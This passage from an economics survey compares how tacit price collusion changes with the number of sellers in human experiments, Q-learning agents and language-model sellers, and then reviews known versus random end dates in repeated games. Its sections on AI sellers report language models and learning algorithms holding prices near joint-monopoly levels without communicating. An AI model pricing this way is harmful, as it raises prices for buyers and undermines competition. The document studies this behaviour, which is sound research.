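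Pairs collude more than larger groups in every row, but the level of collusion varies widely, and some pairs barely collude. Feinberg and colleagues ran 85 markets in which people chose output for 7 to 12 periods. Average output was within 3 percent of the one-shot Nash level whether there were two, three or four sellers, even though the instructions in several sessions stated which choices would earn the group the most. Prices fell as sellers were added, but only because the competitive price fell.

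They also looked for the trade-off between the number of sellers and patience that the formula implies. In some of the two-seller markets, payments shrank by 10 percent each period. Average output was 55.4 with shrinking payments and 54.4 without them, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This isn't surprising, since there was so little collusion for impatience to reduce.

### Markets that run for 1,200 periods

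Seven periods, or even 25, may be too few for people to learn to collude. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013) therefore shortened each period to four seconds and ran 1,200 of them in under two hours. The 72 participants were put in groups of two or three, and each chose how much to produce. They didn't know the profit formula, but after each period they saw what every seller in their group had produced and earned. Everyone got new rivals after 400 periods and again after 800.

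For the first 50 periods, the markets were extremely competitive, as in earlier experiments. Many participants copied whichever rival had earned the most, which pushes output up. Output then began to fall. In the two-seller markets, median output went from 4.54 in the first 50 periods to 0.28 in the last 400, compared with a one-shot Nash output of 3 per seller and a joint-monopoly output of 0.1. Median profit in the last 400 periods was 68.5 out of a possible 69, a collusion index of 0.98.

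The groups of three also moved toward collusion, but much more slowly. Their median output fell from 3.46 to 2.08, compared with a Nash output of 2.67, and their median profit in the last 400 periods gives a collusion index of only 0.13. One group, however, was colluding perfectly by the end. Under the formula, the critical discount factor in these markets is 0.58 for two sellers and 0.67 for three, which is a modest difference given how much the results differed.

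In *From Imitation to Collusion*, a comment on that experiment, Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015) repeated it with groups of two and four. They used a more standard demand curve and kept each group together for all 1,200 periods, which should have made collusion easier. Three of the six pairs sustained the joint-monopoly output, and the other three settled near the Nash output. None of the six groups of four became permanently collusive. One came close around period 800 but then returned to the Nash level, and three others stayed near the point where price equals cost.

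Over the last 400 periods, average profits give a collusion index of 0.33 for the pairs and −0.77 for the groups of four. More time would probably not have helped the larger groups, since their output stopped falling after about 600 periods. Six markets of each size is a small sample, but the gap is very large, and the critical discount factors (0.53 and 0.61) are again close together.

The way people learned to collude may explain the gap. Friedman and colleagues found that late in the experiment, participants tended to move their output towards the average of their rivals' output. In a pair, this works well as both reward and punishment, because each seller follows the other's cuts and increases. In a group of four, one seller's change moves the average that each rival sees by only a third as much. Rivals therefore respond weakly when a seller cuts output to lead the group, and that seller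 loses sales in the meantime. They also punish cheating only weakly.

### Three sellers or four

Competition authorities care a lot about the difference between three sellers and four, because many proposed mergers between mobile phone networks would reduce the number of major operators from four to three. Experiments comparing three sellers with four have produced conflicting results.

In his thesis, Horstmann pooled the earlier experiments and found that pairs were clearly more collusive than groups of three or four. Groups of three and four looked about equally collusive, but only three of the studies had tested both. He therefore ran his own experiment, with 60 periods, slightly different products and full information about rivals' choices and profits. It had about a dozen markets of each size, both for sellers who chose prices and for sellers who chose output. In another version, one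 seller had a better product than the rest.

Horstmann again found no statistically significant difference between three and four sellers, and concluded that a market with three firms may be just as competitive as one with four. Yet the collusion index was lower with four sellers in every version. It fell from 0.61 to 0.39 when sellers chose prices, from 0.25 to 0.20 when they chose output, and from 0.32 to 0.21 when one seller had a better product. Horstmann pointed out that failing to detect a difference doesn't prove there isn't one.

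Two years later, *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) reached the opposite conclusion. It combines a meta-analysis with two experiments that had 368 participants in total, compared with 296 in the thesis, and reports that collusion decreases strictly from two sellers to three and from three to four. This result is more believable because the thesis's own experimental figures point in the same direction. The decrease from three to four is probably real but smaller than the decrease from two to three, and an experiment with a dozen markets of each size can easily miss it.

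The same data also show that four sellers can collude to some extent. In Horstmann's price-setting markets, groups of four earned 39 percent of the extra profit available from full collusion, without exchanging messages. Huck and colleagues found that markets with four or five sellers were never collusive, but the sellers in those markets chose output. Sellers who choose prices tend to be more collusive by this measure.

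### More rivals or more temptation?

Adding a seller to an ordinary market adds a rival and also makes undercutting more profitable relative to colluding. Horstmann's experiment provides weak evidence that the temptation to undercut isn't the only factor in collusion. Its two-seller price markets and four-seller output markets had the same critical discount factor, 0.57, but their collusion indices were 0.81 and 0.20. However, these markets also differed in whether sellers chose prices or output. Within either type of market, temptation rises with the number of sellers, so the data cannot separate their effects.

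Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, a study from Osaka University, tried to separate them by design. In their market, each seller's price is

81 − (own output + θ × total output of rivals)

In an ordinary market with identical goods, θ, the weight on rivals' output in a seller's price, is 1. Hanaki and Masiliūnas set it to 3 with two sellers, 1.5 with three and 1 with four, so that rivals affected a seller's price only through their average output. This kept the joint-monopoly output, the Nash output, the profits at both and the critical discount factor (0.61) the same for every group size. They compared these adjusted markets with ordinary ones in an experiment with 360 participants and 20 periods.

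In the ordinary markets, pairs produced 1.02 times the Nash output and groups of four produced 1.30 times, which is the usual effect of having more sellers. In the adjusted markets, groups of two, three and four produced 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00 times the Nash output, and their profits did not differ significantly either. Hanaki and Masiliūnas concluded that authorities worried about collusion should look at incentives rather than the number of firms.

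Part of the usual effect may come from sellers' mistakes. Sellers in the ordinary markets could produce anything from 0 to 50. A seller who chose at random would produce 25 on average, slightly below the Nash output for a pair (26.7) but far above that for a group of four (16). Careless choices would therefore make the larger market look more competitive, even if no seller had considered colluding. Hanaki and Masiliūnas worked this out for sellers who usually, but not always, choose the more profitable options, and found the same pattern. In the adjusted markets, the Nash output was in the middle of the permitted range, so errors in either direction roughly cancelled out.

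When Hanaki and Masiliūnas reversed the numbering of the options, the collusion index based on output changed by 0.24, much more than it changed with the number of sellers. Participants seemed to like the number 10, which stood for a fairly high output under one numbering and a fairly low output under the other.

The study is good evidence that some of the measured effect of the number of sellers comes from incentives and from the range of choices. It is weaker evidence that the number of rivals doesn't matter for collusion, because even the pairs hardly colluded, which left little collusion for two more sellers to reduce. The pairs' collusion index, based on output, was −0.10 in the ordinary markets and 0.05 in the adjusted ones.

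In the adjusted markets, sellers in pairs chose an output closer to the joint-monopoly level than to the Nash level in 5.8 of the 20 periods on average, compared with 4.1 in groups of three and 3.0 in groups of four. Hanaki and Masiliūnas attribute this to more varied choices in pairs, where sellers also chose very high outputs more often. That is plausible, but some of the low outputs could have been attempts to start colluding, which people in larger groups made less often. Testing whether extra rivals alone can break up collusion would require the same adjustment in markets where pairs do learn to collude, such as those with 1,200 periods.

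## Number of sellers among AI agents

People in groups of three or four collude much less than pairs do, although the formula for patient sellers predicts only a small difference. Extra rivals might reduce collusion less among software sellers than among people, since software can practise for millions of periods, or they might reduce it more, because each new seller adds to what every program has to learn.

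### Q-learning sellers

In the 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues, the collusion index averaged 0.85 with two Q-learning sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Impatience cannot explain the drop, because the sellers' discount factor of 0.95 was far above the critical value for sustaining collusion at every market size.

The way these programs learn explains part of this effect. A seller's table grows from 3,375 cells with two sellers to about 50,000 with three and more than 750,000 with four. Calvano and colleagues let experimentation fade at the same rate in all three cases, so random choice alone gives each cell about 20 visits with two sellers and about one with three, and reaches fewer than one cell in ten with four. When they let three sellers experiment for longer and lowered the learning rate to match, the index rose to about 0.75.

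When the sellers explored more, their profits rose, and they more often ended up playing best responses to each other. This is also evidence against the theory that Q-learning sellers charge high prices mainly because they explore too little, since more exploration should then have lowered profits.

Punishments were longer and generally harsher with three or four sellers than with two. Some of the extra punishment is needed to make price cuts unprofitable. With two sellers, the best price cut gains 0.074 and the price-cutter loses 0.114 in a single period at the competitive price, so one period of full punishment is enough. With four sellers, the cut gains 0.154 and a period of punishment costs only 0.120, so the punishment has to last at least two periods. The critical discount factor doesn't reflect this difficulty because it assumes that punishment lasts forever. Programs that return to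 high prices after a few periods need more patience than the critical discount factor implies, or a longer punishment, and the problem gets worse as sellers are added.

Calvano and colleagues thought that, as the number of sellers grew, collusion declined more slowly among their programs than among people. The size of the difference depends on which experiment with people is used for comparison. The programs colluded only slightly more than the people in Horstmann's price-setting markets when there were two or three sellers (by 0.04 and 0.03 on the index), but clearly more when there were four (by 0.17). In Fonseca and Normann's experiment, collusion among people almost vanished with four sellers, so the programs scored 0.50 higher. These markets differed in too many ways for a fair comparison between people and software.

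### People and programs in the same market

Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, put people and Q-learning sellers in the same market. Two or three sellers offer identical goods that cost nothing to make, and each picks a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated buyers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller if the price is 4 or less, and sellers tied for the lowest price split the buyers equally. The joint-monopoly price is 4. Whole-number prices allow more than one competitive outcome, and Werner uses a price of 1 as the benchmark.

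The programs had a discount factor of 0.95. Each game between people had a 95 percent chance of continuing after every round, which should give the future about the same weight. The 123 participants played three games, of 25, 17 and 11 rounds, and met new rivals in each. The table shows average market prices.

| | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| People, first game | 2.140 | 1.571 |
| People, second game | 2.749 | 1.947 |
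| People, third game | 2.842 | 2.403 |
| Q-learning sellers | 3.975 | 2.259 |

Pairs of programs colluded almost perfectly and charged significantly more than pairs of people in every game. Adding a third seller lowered the programs' price index from 0.99 to 0.42, while the people's index in their last game fell only from 0.61 to 0.47. Groups of three programs charged more than groups of three people in the first two games, but by the third game there was no detectable difference. Werner concludes that adding sellers restores competition more among programs than among people.

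The human results in this comparison are less certain. They come from ten independent groups for the two-seller markets and seven for the three-seller markets, and the difference between the two market sizes was no longer statistically significant by the third game. People were also still raising their prices when the experiment ended. Werner later ran sessions with six games instead of three, and the comparison with the programs gave the same result.

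Werner simulated ten million markets of each size, covering 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate, and then used the settings that produced the best individual program, judged by its profit and by how hard it was to exploit. A firm choosing pricing software might well do something similar. The choice of settings affects the results much more with three sellers than with two. Across all the settings, 53 percent of the three-seller programs learned to charge the competitive price, compared with 1 percent under the chosen settings. Pairs almost never learned this under any settings. A typical group of three programs is therefore less collusive than the table suggests, although Werner reports that the comparison with people is similar under other settings.

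### Why the third seller hurt the programs

The best two-seller program followed a rule known in prisoner's dilemma research as *win-stay, lose-shift*. It charges 4 if everyone charged 4 or everyone charged 1 in the last period, and otherwise charges 1. After a price cut, everyone therefore charges the competitive price for one period and then returns to 4.

With two sellers, one period of punishment is enough to deter undercutting. A seller that undercuts to 3 earns 210 over two periods (180, then 30), while one that keeps the high price earns 240 (120 in each). With three sellers, undercutting earns 200 (180, then 20) and keeping the high price earns 160 (80 in each), so the other sellers would have to punish undercutting for two periods to deter it.

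The programs' learned strategies fit this arithmetic. Under the chosen settings, 39 percent of the two-seller programs used some version of win-stay, lose-shift, compared with 9 percent of the three-seller programs. Punishments, when they occurred, lasted an average of 1.2 periods with two sellers and 2.3 periods with three. A longer punishment is probably harder to learn because several programs have to go through the same sequence of prices together. Among the best three-seller programs, most of the longer punishments followed price paths that each occurred in only one simulation.

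In 38 percent of the three-seller simulations, the programs did not punish undercutting at all. Undercutting was unprofitable in 63 percent of the three-seller simulations, compared with 81 percent of those with two sellers.

Werner also had people compete against copies of the best program, which had stopped learning by then. The participants knew which of their rivals were programs but not what rule they followed. Average prices over all three games were:

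| Sellers in the market | Average price |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person, one program | 2.61 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people, one program | 1.32 |
| One person, two programs | 2.48 |

A person who faced two programs charged nearly as high a price as a person who faced one, but replacing one of the two programs with a second person cut the price almost in half. The drop may occur because, after a price cut, the program returns to a price of 4 only once every seller has charged 1 in the same period. One person can bring this about alone, but two people both have to charge 1 in the same period without being able to talk.

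This is some of the best evidence that strategic uncertainty, rather than the number of sellers as such, hinders collusion. Each person adds uncertainty about what will happen next, while a program with a fixed rule adds little once its rivals have worked out the rule. The evidence isn't conclusive, because there were only seven independent groups for the markets with two people and one program, and the difference between their prices and those in markets with three people was only weakly significant (p = 0.07).

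### Two to five copies of a language model

A new rival adds only one price per period to the history in a language-model seller's prompt, because the seller has no table to fill. Keppo and colleagues ran ten markets for each number of sellers from two to five. Every seller was a copy of their standard model and was told to use a discount factor of 0.95. Collusion still weakened as the number of sellers grew, though less than it appears to in their published figures.

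Those figures use the two-seller competitive price of 1.47 as the benchmark for every market, and the paper's appendix gives no benchmarks for larger markets. The table below therefore uses each market's own benchmarks. Its last column shows what the collusion index would be if every seller charged the price in the second column.

| Sellers | Average price | Periods to settle | Percent above 1.47, as published | Percent above own competitive price | Price index | Collusion index |
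|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.801 | 195 | 22 | 22 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 2.000 | 208 | 36 | 46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.632 | 542 | 11 | 23 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.514 (lowest seller) | did not settle | 3 | 15 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

(The price index for two sellers is slightly above the 0.72 given earlier because it uses the unrounded price.)

With the right benchmarks, four sellers raise their price above the competitive level by about the same percentage as two sellers do. But with four sellers the joint-monopoly price is much further above the competitive level, so their increase covers less than half of the gap.

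The correction matters most for the five-seller market, where the price was at least 15 percent above the competitive level, rather than 3 percent. A 3 percent margin would fit Keppo and colleagues' conclusion that sustained collusion fails to emerge there. The 15 percent figure is a minimum because these markets never settled, and in such cases Keppo and colleagues report the lowest seller's price in period 1,000, averaged over the runs. The other four sellers charged at least as much, so the price index for the whole market was at least 0.26.

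The five sellers failed to agree on a price. The 5 percent rule for deciding that a market has settled is harder to meet with more sellers. With two sellers, only one pair of prices has to stay close together, but with five there are ten pairs, and a single seller that tries a new price can restart the count. Some of the increase in settling time would therefore appear even if each seller behaved as before. The five-seller markets are more accurately described as unstable, with prices moderately above the competitive level.

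Oddly, three sellers colluded more successfully than two, possibly because the joint-monopoly price for three sellers happens to be exactly 2.00. A seller in one three-seller market said holding 2.00 "aligns with competitors' pricing strategies". If the sellers chose 2.00 because it is a round number, their perfect score was partly luck, and the same habit would have taken two sellers past their joint-monopoly price of 1.925. The experiment used only one set of demand and cost values, so it can't confirm or rule out this explanation.

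Keppo and colleagues attribute the decline at four and five sellers to strategic uncertainty rather than limited computing ability. They base this on the sellers' written reasons, which sounded confident with three sellers, cautious with four and defensive with five, when several sellers wrote about being undercut or price wars. These texts are weak evidence, since Keppo and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably read a language model's reasoning. A better argument for their conclusion is that the discount factor of 0.95 is well above the 0.62 that five sellers need to sustain collusion, so impatience does not explain the decline if the sellers followed their instructions about the future.

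Language models have shown a similar pattern in auctions. Tolety's *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* studied repeated Dutch auctions in which a platform posts payouts and each bidder decides when to accept. The bidders could not communicate. Several models reached prices above the competitive level in small auctions, but the auctions became competitive as the number of bidders grew.

Some bidders coordinated by accepting at an obvious moment that others were likely to pick too, and others by waiting as long as the theoretical incentives suggested. *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* derives a threshold for when collusion can last, and the return to competition was consistent with that threshold. For auction design, it concludes that changing the market's structure can reduce collusion more than limiting bidders' capabilities.

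### Two sellers and three sellers, model by model

Both the Keppo markets and the auctions point to less collusion in large markets, but the evidence on the effect of adding a third seller is less consistent. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested eight language models in two-seller and three-seller markets, using the standard demand formula. All sellers in a market ran the same model. The table shows the published collusion indices.

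| Model | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | −0.68 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −0.59 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 |

The index fell for all four models that had colluded as pairs. It rose for three of the other four, but a rise from one negative number to another doesn't mean more collusion. On Lee and Park's benchmarks, sellers who all price at cost score −1.4 in a two-seller market and −1.0 in a three-seller one.

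Each three-seller figure averages only six runs, three for each of two prompts. Both prompts included an instruction to maximise long-run profit, and the second added that a lower price may increase sales. Results varied widely even between runs with the same prompt. Under the first prompt, Sonnet's three-seller index had a mean of 0.41 and a standard deviation of 0.69. Haiku's average combines opposite changes under the two prompts. When the number of sellers rose from two to three, its index fell from 0.72 to 0.02 under the first prompt and rose from 0.02 to 0.35 under the second. Each of these three-seller values comes from only three runs, so either change could be due to chance.

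Lee and Park's two-seller benchmarks also do not match their own demand formula and parameters, which give a competitive profit of 0.223 and a joint-monopoly profit of 0.337, not the reported 0.183 and 0.316. The published index of 1.04 for two Sonnet sellers under the first prompt would be impossible with the correct figures, because no set of prices can earn the sellers more than the joint-monopoly profit.

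If Lee and Park used these figures to calculate their indices, Sonnet's index would still fall sharply, from 0.79 to 0.37, but GPT-5's would barely move, from 0.30 to 0.28, and Haiku's would rise from 0.08 to 0.20. The experiment would then show a clear drop in collusion for only one of the three strongest models.

The differences between models are much larger than any effect of a third seller. Even closely related models can behave very differently. A pair of Keppo and colleagues' standard sellers, which use a version of Qwen-2.5 32B with additional training in reasoning, scored about 0.91, while a pair of ordinary Qwen-2.5 32B sellers scored −1.13 in Lee and Park's experiment.

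The extra training may be responsible, but the prompts also differed. Keppo and colleagues included the unit cost and up to 100 periods of history. Lee and Park included only the previous period's prices and a running total of profit. They left out the unit cost, which may be why some of the smaller models charged prices at or below cost.

### Four copies of the same model

Lee (a different researcher from the Lee of Lee and Park) tested only markets with four sellers, so the experiment can't show what happens when a seller enters, but it shows how collusive a four-seller market can be. Lee used the cheapest current model from each of four companies, with reasoning off or at the minimum. In the markets described here, all four sellers ran the same model. Lee ran 20 simulations of 200 periods for each model and measured the last 50 periods of each run.

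The prompt was a shortened version of Fish and colleagues' first prompt, without the line about not undermining profitability. It included the unit cost and an instruction to maximise long-run profit in a game of unknown length. Every period, each seller received a table of the last 20 periods with all four prices and its own sales and profit. It also received two short notes it had written the period before, one about its plan and one about what it had learned.

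| Model | Average price | Price index | Collusion index | Runs near joint-monopoly profit | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 17 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 1.33 | 0.72 | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 5 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | 1.78 | −0.15 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Four Claude sellers captured 79 percent of the possible gain from collusion, more than Q-learning sellers or people achieved in the four-seller markets described so far. They usually settled on one price between 1.75 and 2.25 within 15 periods and stayed there. Gemini's average would have been higher without the four runs that got stuck at 3.00.

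Hardly any of DeepSeek's markets were close to its average of 24 percent. In about half of the runs, the sellers undercut each other a cent at a time until they were near the competitive price. In the other half, they settled between 1.60 and 2.20.

The GPT sellers did not gain from collusion because prices in most of their markets exceeded the joint-monopoly level. Buyers in the GPT and Gemini markets were worse off on average than under a joint monopoly.

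Retaliation does not seem to keep these prices up. Claude sellers always opened at 2.50 and Gemini sellers at 3.00. For the first 30 periods, both models cut their price about half the time after a rival newly undercut them. Later, Claude sellers cut their price in the period after a new undercut only 18 percent of the time, and Gemini sellers 22 percent. These rates cover all of Lee's markets, including those that mixed models. The market price stayed where it was when the sellers stopped adjusting.

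A seller in such a market could probably have made a lot of money by undercutting. Lee calculates that if three sellers hold the joint-monopoly price and the fourth drops to 1.50, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34. Because rivals seldom respond, it could keep most of that gain for some time, although a cut this deep might provoke a stronger reaction than the smaller cuts Lee mostly observed.

If the sellers don't look for opportunities to profit by undercutting each other, the usual reasons why a fourth seller makes collusion harder apply much less. A larger gain from undercutting has no effect on a seller that isn't testing lower prices. The high prices would also be vulnerable to any entrant whose software did test lower ones.

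### One model with two very different scores

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.79 with four sellers in Lee's experiment but only 0.19 with three in Lee and Park's. Theory and most of the evidence suggest that the larger market should be less collusive. Correcting Lee and Park's benchmarks barely changes their three-seller figure. Haiku scored only 0.02 under their first prompt, which is closer to Lee's because it doesn't mention that lower prices attract buyers.

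The most important difference is probably how much history the sellers saw. Lee's sellers could compare 20 periods of prices with the resulting sales and profits, while Lee and Park's sellers saw one period of prices and a running total of profit. A seller can't tell from a running total how much it earned last period, so it is unlikely to discover that a high price is profitable. With only one period of prices, it also can't tell whether a rival's current price is a lasting change or a brief experiment.

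Lee's sellers also passed notes to themselves from one period to the next, while Lee and Park's prompts included no such notes. Sellers can use these notes to carry over a plan to hold the price, and 97 percent of the notes that Claude sellers wrote across all of Lee's markets contained "hold" or "maintain". However, when Fish and colleagues replaced GPT-4's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, prices rose by only 0.039. An effect of that size would explain only a small part of the gap, although notes carried over for 200 periods might have a larger cumulative effect than a single replacement.

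Another difference is that Claude sellers in Lee's markets chose their own opening price, always 2.50, and then lowered it, while Lee and Park gave their sellers a random initial price. If Haiku tends to stop adjusting its price after a while, as it did in Lee's markets, a low starting price could keep prices low.

Finally, Lee scored only the last 50 of 200 periods, after most Claude markets had settled, while Lee and Park averaged all 300 periods. Including the early periods could change the average a great deal in a market that settled slowly, but would change it little in one that settled quickly, since 20 unsettled periods make up only 7 percent of the total.

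Some of Lee and Park's Haiku markets may have been slow to settle. They show a three-seller run under the first prompt in which Haiku settles just below the joint-monopoly price. But the three runs with that prompt have a mean score of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.13, so none can have scored much above 0.2. Either the sellers spent most of the run shown far from their final price, or the published figures contain another error.

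Nobody has tested these differences one at a time. Until someone does, the gap between 0.79 and 0.19 is better evidence of how much a seller's prompt and memory matter than of how a fourth seller affects prices.

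## Known and unknown end dates in theory and among people

Many pairs in the market-size experiments colluded even though they knew which period would be the last. Standard theory rules this out, because a known last period removes the threat of punishment in every period.

### Reasoning back from the last period

In a version of Harrington's example, two firms meet for exactly ten periods. In each period, they earn 4 each if both charge the high price and 2 each if both charge the low price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 6 and the other earns 1.

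Nothing follows period 10, so each firm charges the low price then, because it earns more in that period whatever happened in the first nine. Since both firms will charge the low price in period 10 anyway, threatening to do so can't deter a price cut in period 9, and both firms cut then too. The same argument applies to period 8, then to period 7, and so on back to the first period. Each firm ends up with 20 over the ten periods instead of 40.

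Economists call this reasoning *backward induction*. It gives the same answer whether there are ten periods or ten thousand, and however patient the firms are. But it requires each firm to be certain that its rival reasons this way, that the rival is certain of the same thing about it, and so on through every step.

### An end that could come at any time

Now suppose that after every period there is a 95 percent chance that the market continues. The second period takes place with probability 0.95, the third with probability 0.95², and so on. A firm that earns 4 in every period can expect a total of

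4 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 4/(1 − 0.95) = 80

If the market has a 0.95 probability of continuing after each period, holding the high price is worth the same as in the endless market with a discount factor of 0.95. The *continuation probability* acts as the discount factor, and if firms also discount the future, the effective discount factor is the product of the two. The expected number of periods is 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20.

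A market that everyone knows will close after 20 periods has the same expected length as the one with the random end, but backward induction applies only to the first. Under the random end, a firm that has reached period 20 can still expect 20 periods, counting the current one, just as it could at the start, so it always has future profit to lose.

Experimenters study endless games in the laboratory by ending them at random, usually by rolling a die after each period. In theory this is equivalent to discounting future payoffs, but people don't treat the two as exactly equal. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) compared several ways of creating the same discount factor and found that people defected more when they expected the interaction to last longer.

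### How collusion can survive a known end

In a prisoner's dilemma, such as Harrington's example, each player does better by undercutting (defecting), but both do better if they hold the high price (cooperating) than if both undercut. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) that backward induction fails if a firm has some doubt about what kind of rival it faces. The rival might, for instance, be a firm that always copies the other firm's last price. A calculating firm then has a reason to imitate such a firm, because an early price cut would reveal that it is calculating and lead to low prices for the rest of the game. It holds the high price at first and undercuts as the end approaches. Both firms may in fact be calculating, since the theory assumes only a doubt about the rival.

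In 1985, Benoit and Krishna examined games with several one-shot equilibria, some better for the players than others. In a market like this, sellers can reward or punish each other in the last periods by choosing a higher or lower competitive price. In Werner's market, for example, prices are whole numbers, and with two sellers, prices of 0, 1 and 2 are all competitive. If both sellers charge 2, each earns 60, and a seller who undercut to 1 would also earn 60.

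Suppose the two sellers plan to charge 4 for eight periods and 2 for the last two, but to charge 0 for the rest of the game if either departs from the plan. A seller who undercuts in period 8 gains 60 but then loses 60 in each of the last two periods, so undercutting is unprofitable. Undercutting in the last two periods gains nothing, because 2 is already a competitive price. The plan works even if neither seller has any doubt about the other, but only in a market with more than one competitive outcome. Harrington's example has only one, and so does the test market with logit demand if sellers can charge any price.

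In a 1980 work on oligopoly, Radner assumed that sellers are content with nearly the best profit. If both firms in the ten-period example always charge the high price, each earns 40. The most a firm could earn against such a rival is 42, by undercutting only in period 10. A firm that ignores gains of 5 percent has no reason to undercut, and over 100 periods the possible gain shrinks to half a percent. The assumption is hardest to believe in the last period, when the same cut raises that period's profit by half.

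Collusion can also survive if both sellers know that the game will end but neither knows exactly what the other knows about the date. In *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012), each player received a private signal about the number of periods, one correct and the other five too low. This made cooperation until the second-to-last period an equilibrium, and many participants kept cooperating. Salmi (2024) proved in *Private Information about the Game Horizon* that cooperation can last even when the players' private deadlines are so closely related that the end is almost common knowledge.

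### Learning to undercut before the end

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 first-year students in Bielefeld play a ten-period game 25 times, changing opponents after each game. The students sat in separate rooms and chose "high price" or "low price" over an intercom. Each student earned 60 pfennigs if both chose the high price and 10 if both chose the low price. If only one chose the low price, that student earned 145 and the other lost 50.

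The students first had to learn to cooperate. In what became the standard pattern, both students in a pair charged the high price for at least four periods in a row, and once one of them undercut, both charged the low price to the end. Only 5 of 18 pairs followed this pattern in the fifth game, but in the last five games, 99 percent of pairs either followed it or kept the high price throughout. Stoecker had earlier found the same pattern in repeated-game experiments that included price-setting duopolies.

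Students then began planning to undercut earlier, and the average intended period fell from 9.2 in the 13th game to 7.4 in the 25th. When an opponent had undercut first, Selten and Stoecker had to work out a student's intention from written comments or stated expectations, so these averages are partly estimates. But the decline appeared in all six groups of students. By the last game, the average was 5.5 in one group and 9.0 in another.

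Selten and Stoecker proposed a simple learning rule to explain the shift. A player whose opponent undercut first will sometimes plan to undercut one period earlier in the next game. A player who undercut first will sometimes wait one period longer, since the opponent might have kept cooperating. In a small group that follows this rule exactly, cooperation eventually disappears, though this can take a very long time. Small departures from the rule might stop the decline.

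The theory of Kreps and colleagues predicts that even beginners will cooperate early and undercut late, and the order in which the students learned these behaviors is a problem for it. But three of the 35 students refused on principle ever to undercut, so the others had reason to suspect that an opponent might refuse too.

### Fixed and random ends compared

A random end usually makes a game's length uncertain and, if the chance of continuing is high, also makes the game longer on average. Dal Bó (2004), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, published in 2005, separated the two effects in an experiment with 390 students. In half of the sessions, a roll of a four-sided die after each period determined whether the game continued. The chance of continuing was either one half or three quarters, giving an expected length of two or four periods. In the other sessions, games lasted exactly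 one, two or four periods. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices from the fourth game onwards.

| End of the game | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, four periods expected | 46.2 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 34.6 |
| Known, four periods | 34.6 | 21.6 | 19.0 | 10.6 |
| Random, two periods expected | 30.9 | 26.1 | 19.9 | 12.5 |
| Known, two periods | 13.3 | 6.9 | – | – |
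| Known, one period | 10.3 | – | – | – |

The known end lowered cooperation from the first period on. Still, people who knew they would play four periods together cooperated in the first one more than three times as often as people who met only once, whereas the two rates would have been equal under backward induction.

The difference between fixed and random ends grew with experience. Between the first and the tenth game, cooperation over all periods fell from 32 to 21 percent in games that lasted exactly four periods. It rose from 40 to 46 percent in games with a random end and the same expected length. In a separate test, 93 percent of people guessed the right length or a shorter one, so overestimating the length of random-end games is unlikely to explain the higher cooperation in them.

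Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs, with critical discount factors of 0.54 and 0.45. A one-half chance of continuing meets the theoretical condition for cooperation only under the second set. At that chance, both players cooperated in 3 percent of cases under the first set and 19 percent under the second. People therefore responded to the condition, but most of them did not cooperate even when it was met.

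In *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, Normann and Wallace (2004) found that how the game ended had no significant effect on cooperation. Forty pairs of students each played one long game, with ten pairs under each of four ending rules. The first group knew that the game would last 22 periods. The second knew only that it would last at least 22. For the third and fourth groups, the chance of continuing after each period from period 22 on was one sixth and five sixths, respectively. Over the first 22 periods, the four groups' cooperation rates were 42, 51, 60 and 61 percent, in that order.

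The known end significantly reduced cooperation in periods 20 to 22, and none of the other rules caused a comparable drop. The results for the two random ends were almost identical, although in theory a one-sixth chance of continuing is too low to sustain cooperation.

This is weak evidence that a known end leaves earlier periods unaffected. With only ten pairs per rule and large differences between pairs, even a gap of 18 percentage points could be due to chance. Under the known end, three pairs cooperated in almost every period and three almost never did. Each person played the game only once, so nobody could learn from how an earlier game ended. The journal version, *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma experiment* (Normann and Wallace, 2012), suggests that people may need to repeat the whole game before backward induction has much effect on how they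 play.

### How risky it is to cooperate

The earlier calculation of how sure a seller must be of its rivals before it holds the high price also works for two players and a known end. It compares just two plans: cooperating until someone defects and then defecting for good, or defecting from the beginning. The *riskiness* of cooperation is the lowest probability of meeting a cooperator at which the first plan pays as well as the second. (Its technical name is the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting.)

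In the ten-period version of Harrington's example, two cooperators earn 40 each and two defectors 20 each. If a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns 1 + 9 × 2 = 19 and the defector 6 + 9 × 2 = 24. With a probability p of meeting a cooperator, cooperating is at least as good when

40p + 19(1 − p) ≥ 24p + 20(1 − p)

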